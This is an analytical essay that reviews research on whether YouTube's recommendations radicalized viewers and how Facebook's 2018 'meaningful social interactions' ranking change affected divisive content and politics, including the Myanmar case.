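On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos (those that come close to breaking its rules) and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. People could still find the videos on the site by searching or by subscribing to the channels. YouTube said in June that watch time from recommendations of these videos had fallen by 50 percent, and in December that it had fallen by 70 percent. According to Chen and colleagues, the 70 percent figure covers only recommendations of videos from channels the viewer does not subscribe to.

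Working independently of YouTube, Faddoul and colleagues collected the next videos that the site suggested after the latest upload from each of about 1,100 news and information channels, every day from October 2018 to February 2020. They then used a text classifier to estimate which suggestions were conspiracy videos. At its standard threshold, the classifier correctly flagged 86 percent of the videos that a human reader judged conspiratorial, and 78 percent of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial by that same standard.

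The estimated share of conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10 percent in late 2018, fell steadily from April 2019 and briefly reached 3 percent in early June. Faddoul and colleagues also calculated a share that gave more weight to suggestions beside popular videos. This weighted share rose again after May 2019 and ended only 40 percent below its level at the time of the announcement. The researchers suggest that creators may have learned to evade the new rules, that YouTube may have replaced manual review with software, or that it may have relaxed its criteria because engagement fell.

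The cut was also uneven. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20 percent of the conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5 percent. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5 percent to 25 percent. Faddoul and colleagues found no recommendations of conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus, though many such videos were on the site. They conclude that YouTube could demote a topic when it chose to. However, the data come from browsers without viewing history, so they don't show what a regular viewer of conspiracy videos saw.

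YouTube's own figures support part of the charge. If the cut removed 70 percent of the time that non-subscribers spent watching borderline videos through recommendations, the recommender had been bringing those videos a substantial audience. Some of those viewers may have later found the videos in other ways, and the figures don't measure their opinions.

Because the cut happened at a known time, it could have served as a natural experiment. If recommendations had been creating extremists, fewer people should have moved towards extremist channels after the middle of 2019. Testing this would require records of what the same people saw, watched and believed before and after the cut. Researchers who started later could not collect the earlier records, and Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*,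 say that recreating the earlier YouTube is, to their knowledge, impossible. A reassuring result from 2020 or 2023 is therefore weak evidence about whether Tufekci was right in 2018.

### Paths from milder to more extreme channels

The evidence that goes back furthest comes from user comments. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) gathered more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They separated ordinary media channels from political ones, which they sorted into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" included academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" included right-wing activists who disavow white supremacy but flirt with its ideas, and the "alt-right" included channels that support a white ethnostate and similar aims.

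About half of the people who commented on alt-right channels in 2018 also commented on channels in the two milder groups. Many had started with the milder channels, far more than had started with the media channels. This is good evidence that people moved from milder channels to alt-right ones, as alleged, but not that a large share of the milder channels' viewers did. If a million people comment on milder channels and 5,000 of them later make up half of an extremist audience of 10,000, only 0.5 percent of the million have moved.

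Comments also don't show how a person found a video. To test the recommender separately, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer clicking through them at random. The simulated viewer could easily reach alt-lite channels from the Intellectual Dark Web, but could reach alt-right channels only through channel recommendations, not video recommendations. YouTube had already begun to reduce recommendations of borderline videos when the data was collected.

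Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev, who also mapped recommendations between channels in 2019, disputed the claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers. According to *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), 16 percent of the recommendation paths in Ledwich and Zaitsev's data led from moderate channels to more extreme ones, 11 percent towards the left and 5 percent towards the right. Critics objected that the two had used logged-out accounts with no viewing history. Since YouTube personalizes its recommendations, such accounts cannot show what YouTube recommends to someone who has already watched twenty videos about immigration.

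The objection to Ledwich and Zaitsev's use of logged-out recommendations is sound, but the missing watch history matters more than the missing login. YouTube can personalize a logged-out browser through cookies, and Haroon and colleagues built up watch histories without logging in. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also collected recommendations without a watch history, so the objection applies to evidence on both sides. In 2022 Ledwich, Zaitsev and a third author repeated the work with personalized accounts and found moderate filter bubbles.

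A path to an extreme video is also weak evidence on its own. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube's recommender, describes a study in which viewers could get from anti-extremist videos to extremist ones within two clicks. That is plausible, since both kinds of video use the same words and names. But with 20 suggestions beside each video, two clicks can lead to as many as 400 different videos, and a viewer sees only one or two of them.

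### Accounts with a political history

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran the largest sock-puppet audit, reported in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They gave 100,000 automated accounts a political history by having each watch 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five positions, ranging from very left to very right. They scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right) based on the politicians and commentators followed by the Twitter users who shared the videos. After building its history, each account opened the YouTube homepage and then followed up to 20 "up next" recommendations in a row.

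The homepage closely matched each account's watch history. The top recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5 percent of the very-right accounts and a very-left video for 58 percent of the very-left ones. Both groups also saw some videos from the other side.

Following the recommendations changed the average slant very little, from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very-right ones. The number of very-right videos grew by 37 percent for the very-right accounts. These accounts therefore saw more videos of the kind they already watched, but the videos were hardly more extreme, which is closer to a filter bubble than to a rabbit hole.

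Haroon and colleagues were more worried about 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had labelled extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth, then declined. About 36 percent of all accounts, and 32 percent of those with a centrist history, received at least one of these recommendations.

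The 36 percent is less alarming than it looks, because a constant 2 percent chance at each of 20 steps would expose a third of all accounts. The list of channels is also broad, including religious conservatives, socialists and the Intellectual Dark Web as well as white nationalists and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. The doubling from 1.2 to 2.5 percent is still real, and the accounts had not watched any of these channels during training. It is the clearest sign among the audits of something like a rabbit hole after 2019, though the increase is small.

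Audits disagree about whether YouTube favours a political side. Haroon and colleagues found a tilt to the right, even for accounts with a balanced watch history. Liu and colleagues report that another team, which had real users click through their own recommendations, found a slight centre-right tilt for everyone. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion after testing six invented personas, from far left to far right. Differences in scoring and dates may explain part of the conflict. A general tilt is a separate complaint from radicalization, since a system could favour one side without pushing anyone toward more extreme views.

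### What real viewers watched

Automated accounts click on whatever the researcher tells them to, so Chen and colleagues studied people's own choices by recruiting 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension between July and December 2020. The extension recorded the videos people watched and the recommendations on the page, which most browsing panels miss. The researchers oversampled heavy YouTube users and people who had expressed racial or gender resentment in a 2018 survey, then weighted the results to resemble the adult population.

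Researchers tracked 290 extremist channels, such as that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke, and 322 "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. A small minority of participants with high resentment did most of the watching, and a few of them accounted for most of the total viewing. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Only 3 percent of participants who did not subscribe to any of these channels watched one of their videos after a recommendation.

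Chen and colleagues had measured resentment two years earlier, so watching these videos in 2020 cannot have caused it. Their result is more consistent with viewers seeking out such material than with their stumbling on it. But on a service this large, even 3 percent could be many people, such as 3 million out of 100 million non-subscribers. The 3 percent includes anyone who watched a single video, though, and the alternative category includes Joe Rogan's podcast, which alone accounted for 21.8 percent of the time spent on that category.

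An earlier panel of more than 300,000 people produced similar results. According to Haroon and colleagues' 2022 draft, 31.8 percent of the panel's views of extreme videos came from recommendations beside another video and 8.5 percent came from the homepage. The total, about 40 percent, is well below the 70 percent of all watch time that YouTube attributes to recommendations. The comparison is rough because one figure counts views, the other measures watch time, and they cover different devices. Still, it suggests that recommendations account for a smaller share of viewing for extreme videos than for other videos.

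Reviewers can still interpret this kind of data as evidence against YouTube. *Systematic review* counted six of seven studies as implicating the recommender in pathways to extremist content. One of the six, apparently an early report from Chen and colleagues' project, was a browser study in which 9.2 percent of participants had viewed a video from an extremist channel. The same research can support two different claims, "YouTube recommends extremist videos to some people" and "YouTube was not sending people down rabbit holes".

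### Bots that copy a viewer and then stop choosing

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used what they call counterfactual bots to compare what people watched with what they would have watched by only following recommendations. Neither the audits nor the panels make this comparison. From a panel of 87,988 Americans, they took 125 desktop viewing histories, 93 of them far-right and 32 centrist. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos from it in the same order, so that YouTube had identical information about them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed only recommendations, choosing either the first video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage.

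On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with more moderate videos than the bot that copied the person, the opposite of what we would expect if the rabbit-hole claim were right. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the number of far-right videos in the person's history. It did not change as the bots followed more recommendations. Tests with far-left viewers, and with bots that subscribed to the person's favourite channels, gave similar results.

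In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to videos that a centrist person watched. Far-right videos practically disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 of these. A few remained on the homepage even after 90, and a longer far-right history slowed the change there. A person who loses interest in far-right videos may therefore keep seeing them on the homepage after they have mostly gone from the sidebar.

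This is the strongest evidence against the charge for the period after 2019, but the experiment only compares recommendations alone with recommendations plus a person's own choices. The person whose history the bot copied had been using YouTube with all its recommendations in view, perhaps for years. The experiment therefore cannot show what that person would have watched without a recommender, or whether earlier recommendations had helped form their taste. If the system offered mostly moderate videos and one extreme one, a viewer who always chose the extreme one would look, in this design, like someone with a strong preference of their own.

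The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the researchers gave every video on a channel the same political score. Neither choice seems likely to reverse the result, but a single score would understate how extreme some videos are on a channel that mixes ordinary news with conspiracy theories, as several channels identified by Faddoul and colleagues do.

### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

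Liu and colleagues studied whether watching recommended videos changes what people believe. They built a website that resembled YouTube, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments between 2021 and 2024. In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen, while the other half got two from each side. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before watching and again immediately afterwards.

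The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with the balanced version, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. They also changed how long some people stayed. In one experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer under the slanted version, but in another, moderates who began with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes earlier. These differences are large relative to the average session of 23 minutes, and they don't fit the idea that one-sided recommendations reliably hold attention.

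Opinions barely moved. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. An effect of 0.04 would result if 16 percent of participants moved up one step on every five-point question. Both exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where the slanted version moved conservatives by 0.03 and one group of moderates by 0.05 in a conservative direction. They deserve some weight because this experiment had the largest sample, but they didn't appear in the second experiment, which used the same issue.

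The fourth experiment directly imitated a rabbit hole by showing participants a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalation made no detectable difference. Moderates' views did shift depending on whether the sequence was liberal or conservative, which shows that the questions could detect persuasion.

Liu and colleagues made their recommendations more one-sided than YouTube's own, which partly makes up for the fact that nobody can test the old system. If an exaggerated slant has little effect, a milder one in 2018 probably had little effect of the same kind. The argument is weaker for the material that worried Tufekci. For ethical reasons the researchers didn't try to persuade people of white nationalism or vaccine conspiracies, and most Americans have already heard the arguments about guns and wages. Someone hearing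 for the first time that a secret group runs the government may be easier to persuade. The study's 23 minutes are also short compared with the months or years in stories like Cain's, though long for a laboratory study.

### Creators and their audiences

All these experiments treat the supply of videos as fixed, although ranking may also affect what creators make. Chandio and Nithyanand (2025), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies*, studied both what creators made and what people watched. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking whether respondents would support illegal or violent action for their views on issues such as abortion and immigration. A tracking service recorded the respondents' YouTube viewing between the surveys.

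Chandio and Nithyanand excluded people who had watched fewer than 50 videos, then compared 52 people whose answers had become much more extreme with 286 whose answers had stayed about the same. Speech in the videos the first group watched contained 6.8 percent more angry language and 13 percent more language of grievance. The channels this group favoured published videos with 39.8 percent more anger than the channels it watched less. But 70 percent of the favoured channels were news channels, including CNN, MSNBC and Fox, whereas the others included more entertainment, so part of the contrast is the difference between news and comedy.

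Angry language in what the 52 people whose views hardened watched fell by roughly 30 percent between the first and last quarters of the year, while it rose by 11 percent for those whose views were stable. That pattern is hard to reconcile with a steady shift toward more inflammatory videos.

To see whether creators led viewers or followed them, Chandio and Nithyanand used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help predict current values of another. Among the more extreme group and its favoured channels, more angry videos predicted more angry viewing, and vice versa, with a lag of three days. For language about power and about outsiders, the creators' output predicted viewing, but not the reverse.

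Such a feedback loop is plausible, and through it engagement ranking could do harm even if no single recommendation were extreme. But the evidence for it is thin. Chandio and Nithyanand ran 24 tests, of which about one would be positive by chance alone. For each test, they reported the time lag that gave the strongest result, which makes false positives more likely. A war or a court ruling can also anger creators first and viewers a few days later. The researchers acknowledge that the tests do not establish causation, and the data don't include which videos YouTube recommended.

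### The few heavy viewers

The evidence fairly consistently suggests that YouTube's recommendations have not led the average user down a rabbit hole of extreme videos since 2019. However, a small group watches most of the extreme videos, and the average can hide what happens to them. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' panel, only 1.12 percent of viewing histories consisted heavily of far-right videos. Studies differ in what their designs can reveal about such viewers.

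| Evidence | What it can show about heavy viewers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Comment histories (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues) | Whether they began on milder channels | Why they moved |
| Trained accounts (Haroon and colleagues) | What YouTube offers someone with their history | What they would click on |
| Browser panel (Chen and colleagues) | Their earlier attitudes and how they reach the videos | How they acquired those attitudes |
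| Copying bots (Hosseinmardi and colleagues) | Whether recommendations are milder than what they watch | What first drew them in |
| Opinion experiments (Liu and colleagues) | Very little, since the samples contain few of them | Rare or slow effects |
| Surveys with viewing records (Chandio and Nithyanand) | What people watched while their views hardened | Whether the videos hardened them |

Studying people who already hold extreme views also does not quite test the charge, which concerns people who are moving toward those views and who looked like everyone else when they started. If recommendations drew in one centrist viewer in 1,000, that would be 100,000 people among 100 million viewers, but a sample of 32 centrist histories, like the one used for the bots, would have about a 3 percent chance of including any of them.

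Experiments on opinion have the same difficulty. If 1 percent of participants moved by 0.3 on Liu and colleagues' scale, a drastic change, and nobody else moved, the average would shift by 0.003. The smallest effect their study could detect was about seven times larger. They found no stronger effects when they divided participants by age, education, political interest and YouTube use, but they say they cannot rule out a small, highly susceptible population. They also doubt that a controlled study could recruit enough people to detect one.

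Chen and colleagues raise another possibility, that the susceptible people had been radicalized before 2019. By 2020 they would have been subscribers with firm views, and a panel would record them as having sought out extremist channels. The 2018 survey answers do not rule this out, because YouTube had by then been ranking by watch time for six years. But the same people might have found similar material elsewhere. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research showing that when the right-wing network Parler shut down, its users largely replaced it with other sources.

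YouTube's logs from before 2019 could reduce this uncertainty, at least about viewing. They should show how often people with no earlier interest in extremist channels first reached one through a recommendation, and how many of them kept watching. The company's published figures on the 2019 cut are totals of watch time and don't track individual viewers. Facebook's staff did a comparable analysis of how people came to join extremist groups. The later jury verdict against YouTube did not concern radicalization.

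## Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions"

In 2016, Facebook's researchers examined how people had come to join extremist groups on the site. According to an internal presentation described in Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman's *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), 64 percent of the joins came through Facebook's own recommendation tools, mainly panels that suggested groups.

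The figure counts joins rather than people, and one person can join many groups. It also needs a baseline, such as the share of joins to gardening groups that came from recommendations. If that share was similar, the tools were simply how people found groups of any kind, and some of the joiners would have searched for an extremist group anyway. Still, well before it rebuilt its main feed in January 2018, Facebook had reason to think its recommendations were helping extremist groups grow.

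The 2018 switch is the best-documented change of a ranking objective on any large platform. Most of the evidence comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied and passed to journalists and the US authorities in 2021.

### What Facebook announced, and why

On 11 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would show more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that the aim was for people to connect more with each other and spend less time consuming media in isolation. Facebook already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. In his January announcement, Mosseri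 said it would now also predict which posts a user might want to interact with friends about, and show those higher.

Facebook said it made the change for users' well-being. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with others. *Facebook edits feeds to bring less news, more sharing* (Ortutay, 2018) reported that the company was then facing criticism that social media made people feel depressed and isolated. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

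Facebook also had a business reason for the switch. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company quickly drew up a plan that December to rank by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Hagey and Horwitz (2021), who reviewed the documents for the *Wall Street Journal*, give the fullest account in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. They report that staff feared users might eventually stop using Facebook. Staff never established why interaction had dropped, but they suspected that professional video was part of the problem.

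The two reasons are compatible because, as one employee said in a training video, people may leave a service that is bad for them. But Facebook still optimized for engagement after the change, accepting some loss of time spent on the service in exchange for more comments and reshares.

By that standard, the switch worked. In tests in August 2018, the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose, though time spent fell. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. These surveys are closer to evidence of drift than the Twitter audit is, because users were judging a change over time. Hagey and Horwitz don't report how large the perceived decline was or how the surveys worded the question.

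### The weights, applied to one post

Hagey and Horwitz give the following values from the internal point system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Interactions between people who were not friends counted for 0.3 to 0.5 of the full value, according to *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025).

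In 2018 the online publisher BuzzFeed posted "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, and many commenters criticized BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. If all the comments counted as significant and none of the shares had added text, the post would have earned 480,000 points from comments and 65,000 from shares. Even if every interaction had been between strangers and counted for only 0.3 of its value, the total would have been 163,500 points, the same as 163,500 likes at full value.

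These totals are counted after the fact, but a feed has to predict them. For posts by publishers and politicians, the most important prediction was "downstream MSI", the interaction a post would generate if the user reshared it. In an internal document quoted by Germano and colleagues, a Facebook employee explained that MSI gave value to the chance that the user would reshare such a post for friends to comment on or reshare in turn, and no value to whether the user would like the post.

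Suppose a user has a 2 percent chance of resharing a party's attack on its opponents, and each reshare draws four significant comments from friends. At 30 points per comment, the expected value is 0.02 × 4 × 30, or 2.4 points, not counting further reshares. A 50 percent chance of a like is worth 0.5 points. A post the user will probably ignore can therefore rank above one they have an even chance of liking, because their friends might comment on it.

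### What publishers, parties and staff reported

In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to a senior Facebook official that divisive posts, "junky science" and disturbing news were spreading widely while articles on self-care and animals did poorly. He said his staff felt pressure to produce bad content. BuzzFeed had an interest in the matter, since its traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year.

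Losses at other publishers suggest that the change did not simply reward partisanship. Traffic fell 12 percent at ABC News but 46 percent at Breitbart, a combative right-wing site. Republicans also complained. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, called the talk of a healthier platform a cover for reducing the spread of conservative videos.

Political parties in several countries told Facebook that they had changed what they posted. According to an internal report by two Facebook researchers from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions towards what did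 well on Facebook.

The parties' accounts matter because they describe a change in what gets posted, which experiments on a small share of users can't detect. But the 80 percent figure is one unnamed party's estimate, and parties may find it easier to blame an algorithm than to admit they made a choice. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a digital security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 percent over 15 months. That period began before the change, during the clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of ranking.

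Facebook's data scientists similarly found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that the heavy weight on reshares gave angry users more prominence. They also found that posts from close friends and relatives were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the harm from rewarding comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

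### The fixes Facebook adopted and refused

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Staff later focused on downstream MSI. Tests showed that reducing its role for posts about civic affairs and health helped curb false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg in April 2020 to extend the change to other subjects. Facebook was already making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

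When Zuckerberg refused, Facebook had already fixed, or was fixing, the formula for the categories where staff had the best evidence of harm, about two years after introducing it. He rejected a general rule, which would also have covered political material that the company's software failed to recognize as civic. His refusal is often misread as a decision to knowingly leave political posts under the harmful formula. He also made the change conditional on its effect on MSI, the same metric whose fault it was meant to correct. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political posts.

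Facebook also cut the weight of the angry reaction, which had fallen to zero by October 2021. The extra weight on reactions appears to date from 2017, before the 2018 switch, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* recounts that internal research in 2018 found posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain political misinformation, toxic content or anti-vaccine claims. Reducing the weight limited the spread of such posts. Users also disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts.

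Critics of the press coverage thought the angry emoji was a poor example. Nieman Lab (2021) noted that reactions such as "love", "sad" and "wow" had also counted as five likes. Reason (2021) pointed out that users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that a less common reaction is a stronger sign of interest than a like, so giving it extra weight made some sense.

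Facebook did not set out to reward anger, and across the whole site the formula promoted far more affection. But site-wide totals don't show which political posts it promoted most, and angry reactions may be far more common on those than on wedding photographs. In the 2018 point system, one significant comment was worth six angry reactions, whatever its tone. Reducing the angry reaction's value to zero therefore left in place the larger reward for posts that started arguments in the comments.

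### Facebook's reply

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said some partisan divisions had been growing for many decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people would find ways to exploit any optimization and that the company employed a team to limit the damage. In October 2021, Zuckerberg told investors that news organizations were using leaked documents selectively to paint a false picture of the company.

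Stone was responding to a stronger claim than the one Facebook's data scientists had made. They had written that the change made the platform angrier, which could be true even if polarization began long before 2018. His point about older causes still matters when weighing the evidence, because polarization might have risen after 2018 even without the change.

Zuckerberg's complaint also has some merit, since Haugen chose what to copy and reporters chose what to quote. But Facebook had the full results of its tests and could have published any that supported his account.

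### Testing the change from outside

Germano and colleagues tried to measure the switch's effect on the public without Facebook's data. Their study, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in February 2026, combines a mathematical model of popularity-based ranking with survey evidence from Italy and the United States.

In the model, people look for information about some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Their beliefs follow a bell curve around the truth, and so do the claims in the available articles. The platform ranks articles by popularity:

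popularity = clicks + η × highlights

A highlight is a like, a share or another endorsement, and η (eta) is its weight relative to a click. People tend to click on articles that are high in the ranking or on their own side of the question, so popular articles become more popular. They highlight only articles close to their own belief, and people with more extreme beliefs do so more often. In the simplest version, the probability that someone is willing to highlight at all is

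p = 1 − e^(−z²/2)

where z is the distance, in standard deviations, between the person's belief and the line dividing the two sides. Someone on the line never highlights anything. The probability is 39 percent at one standard deviation and 86 percent at two.

A higher η therefore gives the people at the edges more influence over what everyone sees. In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the model's measure of polarization from 1.8 to 2.8 and its measure of misinformation, the average distance between the truth and the articles people clicked on, from 2.4 to 3.6.

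The result depends on who highlights. When everyone is equally likely to highlight, the same increase in η reduces polarization to 1.3 and misinformation to 1.7, because most people's beliefs lie near the truth. Germano and colleagues cite evidence that extreme users do more of the endorsing in politics, while extreme and moderate users may endorse at similar rates on subjects such as product reviews. That fits Facebook's decision to correct the ranking of civic and health posts first. However, people in the model highlight only what they agree with, so the model leaves out the angry comment, which was worth 30 points and was central to Peretti's complaint.

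### The survey estimates

Germano and colleagues test the prediction with difference-in-differences. They measure how views changed among people exposed to the new ranking, then subtract the change over the same period among people who were less exposed. This removes the effect of anything that moved both groups equally, such as a long-running rise in polarization. The method assumes that both groups' views would have changed by the same amount without the new ranking.

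The Italian analysis uses Ipsos polls from June 2017 to June 2018. Ipsos did not ask about Facebook, so the exposed group is people who said they used the internet to form political opinions. About 60 percent of Italians used Facebook at the time. The US analysis compares Facebook users with users of other social media in six Pew surveys conducted between January 2016 and July 2019, three before the change and three after.

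The table gives the June 2025 working paper's estimates with the fullest set of controls. Affective polarization is the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards its opponents. The last two rows are calculated from the reported standard deviations and standard errors.

| | Italy: outside the moderate centre | Italy: affective polarization | US: "very" liberal or conservative |
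|---|---|---|---|
| Average before the change | 36% | 1.21 | 19% |
| Estimated effect | +4.6 points | +0.067 | +7.2 points |
| Effect in SD | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 95% range | 1.3 to 7.9 points | 0.01 to 0.13 | 0.6 to 13.9 points |

The working paper's text reports an effect on affective polarization of around 0.9 SD, but the numbers in its table give 0.12 SD. An effect of 0.9 SD would be extraordinary for a change in ranking, while 0.12 SD is modest, though still large compared with the effects of less than 0.05 SD that platforms typically find in their own tests.

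The main weakness in the Italian evidence is that the study period overlaps with the general election of March 2018. The effect on ideology became statistically significant only from the third month after the change, which is about when Italy voted. Germano and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that attitudes need time to respond. Their controls remove any effect the campaign had on all Italians, but not an extra effect on those who followed it online.

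Germano and colleagues checked for this by dropping January to March and using April to December 2018 instead, and the estimates became slightly larger. This eases concern about the campaign itself, but less about its aftermath, since new loyalties and a new government persist after an election. Their measure of affective polarization is also sensitive to elections because it uses people's stated probability of voting for each party to represent warmth toward it. A campaign can make voters surer of their choice without making them dislike anyone more.

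The American data identify Facebook users directly, but the sample of 11,234 comes from only six dates, so it is less informative about trends than its size suggests. One of the four versions of the estimate, 4.4 points, is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The effect also looks very large. A rise of seven points from a base of 19 percent would increase the share of Facebook users at the ideological extremes by more than a third, and a change of that size should show up in other national polls.

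Part of the increase could come from changes in who used Facebook. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook users' data, broke in March 2018. If moderates left the site, the remaining users would be more extreme on average, even if none of them had changed their minds. But to produce the full seven-point increase, more than a quarter of users would have had to leave, all of them moderates, so departures can explain only a small part of it.

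Neither dataset records what anyone saw in their feed. The randomized tests of Facebook's feed in 2020 did not detect comparable changes in attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that those tests were too short and covered too few users to show the effect of changing the feed for everyone. That is reasonable, but the Italian election could also explain their own result. The survey evidence makes an effect on political attitudes somewhat more likely but does not establish one.

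### A known date and an inferred harm

Critics of Facebook can point to a fairly clear date for the change they say caused harm, unlike critics of YouTube. Nobody disputes that Facebook changed its objective in early 2018 or that comments and reshares gained influence, though the company introduced the new ranking over several months and the extra weight on reactions seems to be older.

The results of the other three tests differ between what appeared on Facebook and what happened outside it. On the platform, staff measured toxic and false posts, though with the company's own definitions. They also had a good counterfactual, because they compared the existing ranking with one that gave less weight to downstream MSI and found that false content became less common. There is partial agreement about the cause too, since Backstrom said in 2021 that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the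 disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. The rise in angry and unreliable content on Facebook therefore comes close to being a failure event, although outsiders learned of it only through a leak.

The claim that the change harmed politics outside Facebook is an inference from political parties' accounts and two sets of opinion polls. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the 2018 change as an incident, but describes it only as the News Feed "allegedly" boosting misinformation and content that broke Facebook's rules. Facebook could have tested the claim about politics by asking users in its 2018 ranking experiments about their political attitudes as well as the quality of their feeds, but Hagey and Horwitz report no such survey.

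## Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

The worst harm that critics attribute to a ranked feed is the 2017 violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. It began more than four months before Facebook announced its switch to "meaningful social interactions", so the ranking weights introduced in 2018 cannot have contributed to it. But Facebook was already ranking posts partly by engagement by then.

### The events of 2017

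The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. Over several decades the authorities had left most of them stateless and restricted their travel, marriages and schooling. On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts, killing twelve members of the security forces. Within hours the army began what the authorities called "clearance operations" in hundreds of villages, where soldiers shot civilians, raped women and girls, and burned houses with people inside.

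The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) calls an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. It states that at least 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed and that nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh by August 2018. The mission recommended investigating senior generals for genocide.

It also concluded that the army had planned the operations. The army began flying in soldiers and equipment in early August, before the attacks, and armed local men. In October 2016 it had used the same tactics on a smaller scale and driven out some 87,000 people. These preparations matter to the argument about Facebook because they suggest that the generals did not need an angry public to push them to act.

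### What investigators concluded about Facebook

In March 2018 the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). In its report that September, the mission was more cautious, calling the role of social media "significant" and Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate. It asked for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence. In its longer findings, the mission had "no doubt" that hate speech, including on Facebook, had helped create a climate in which people were more receptive to calls for violence.

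These conclusions are about what people posted. Chris Sidoti, one of the mission's three members, later said that the mission had no information about how Facebook's algorithms worked at the time.

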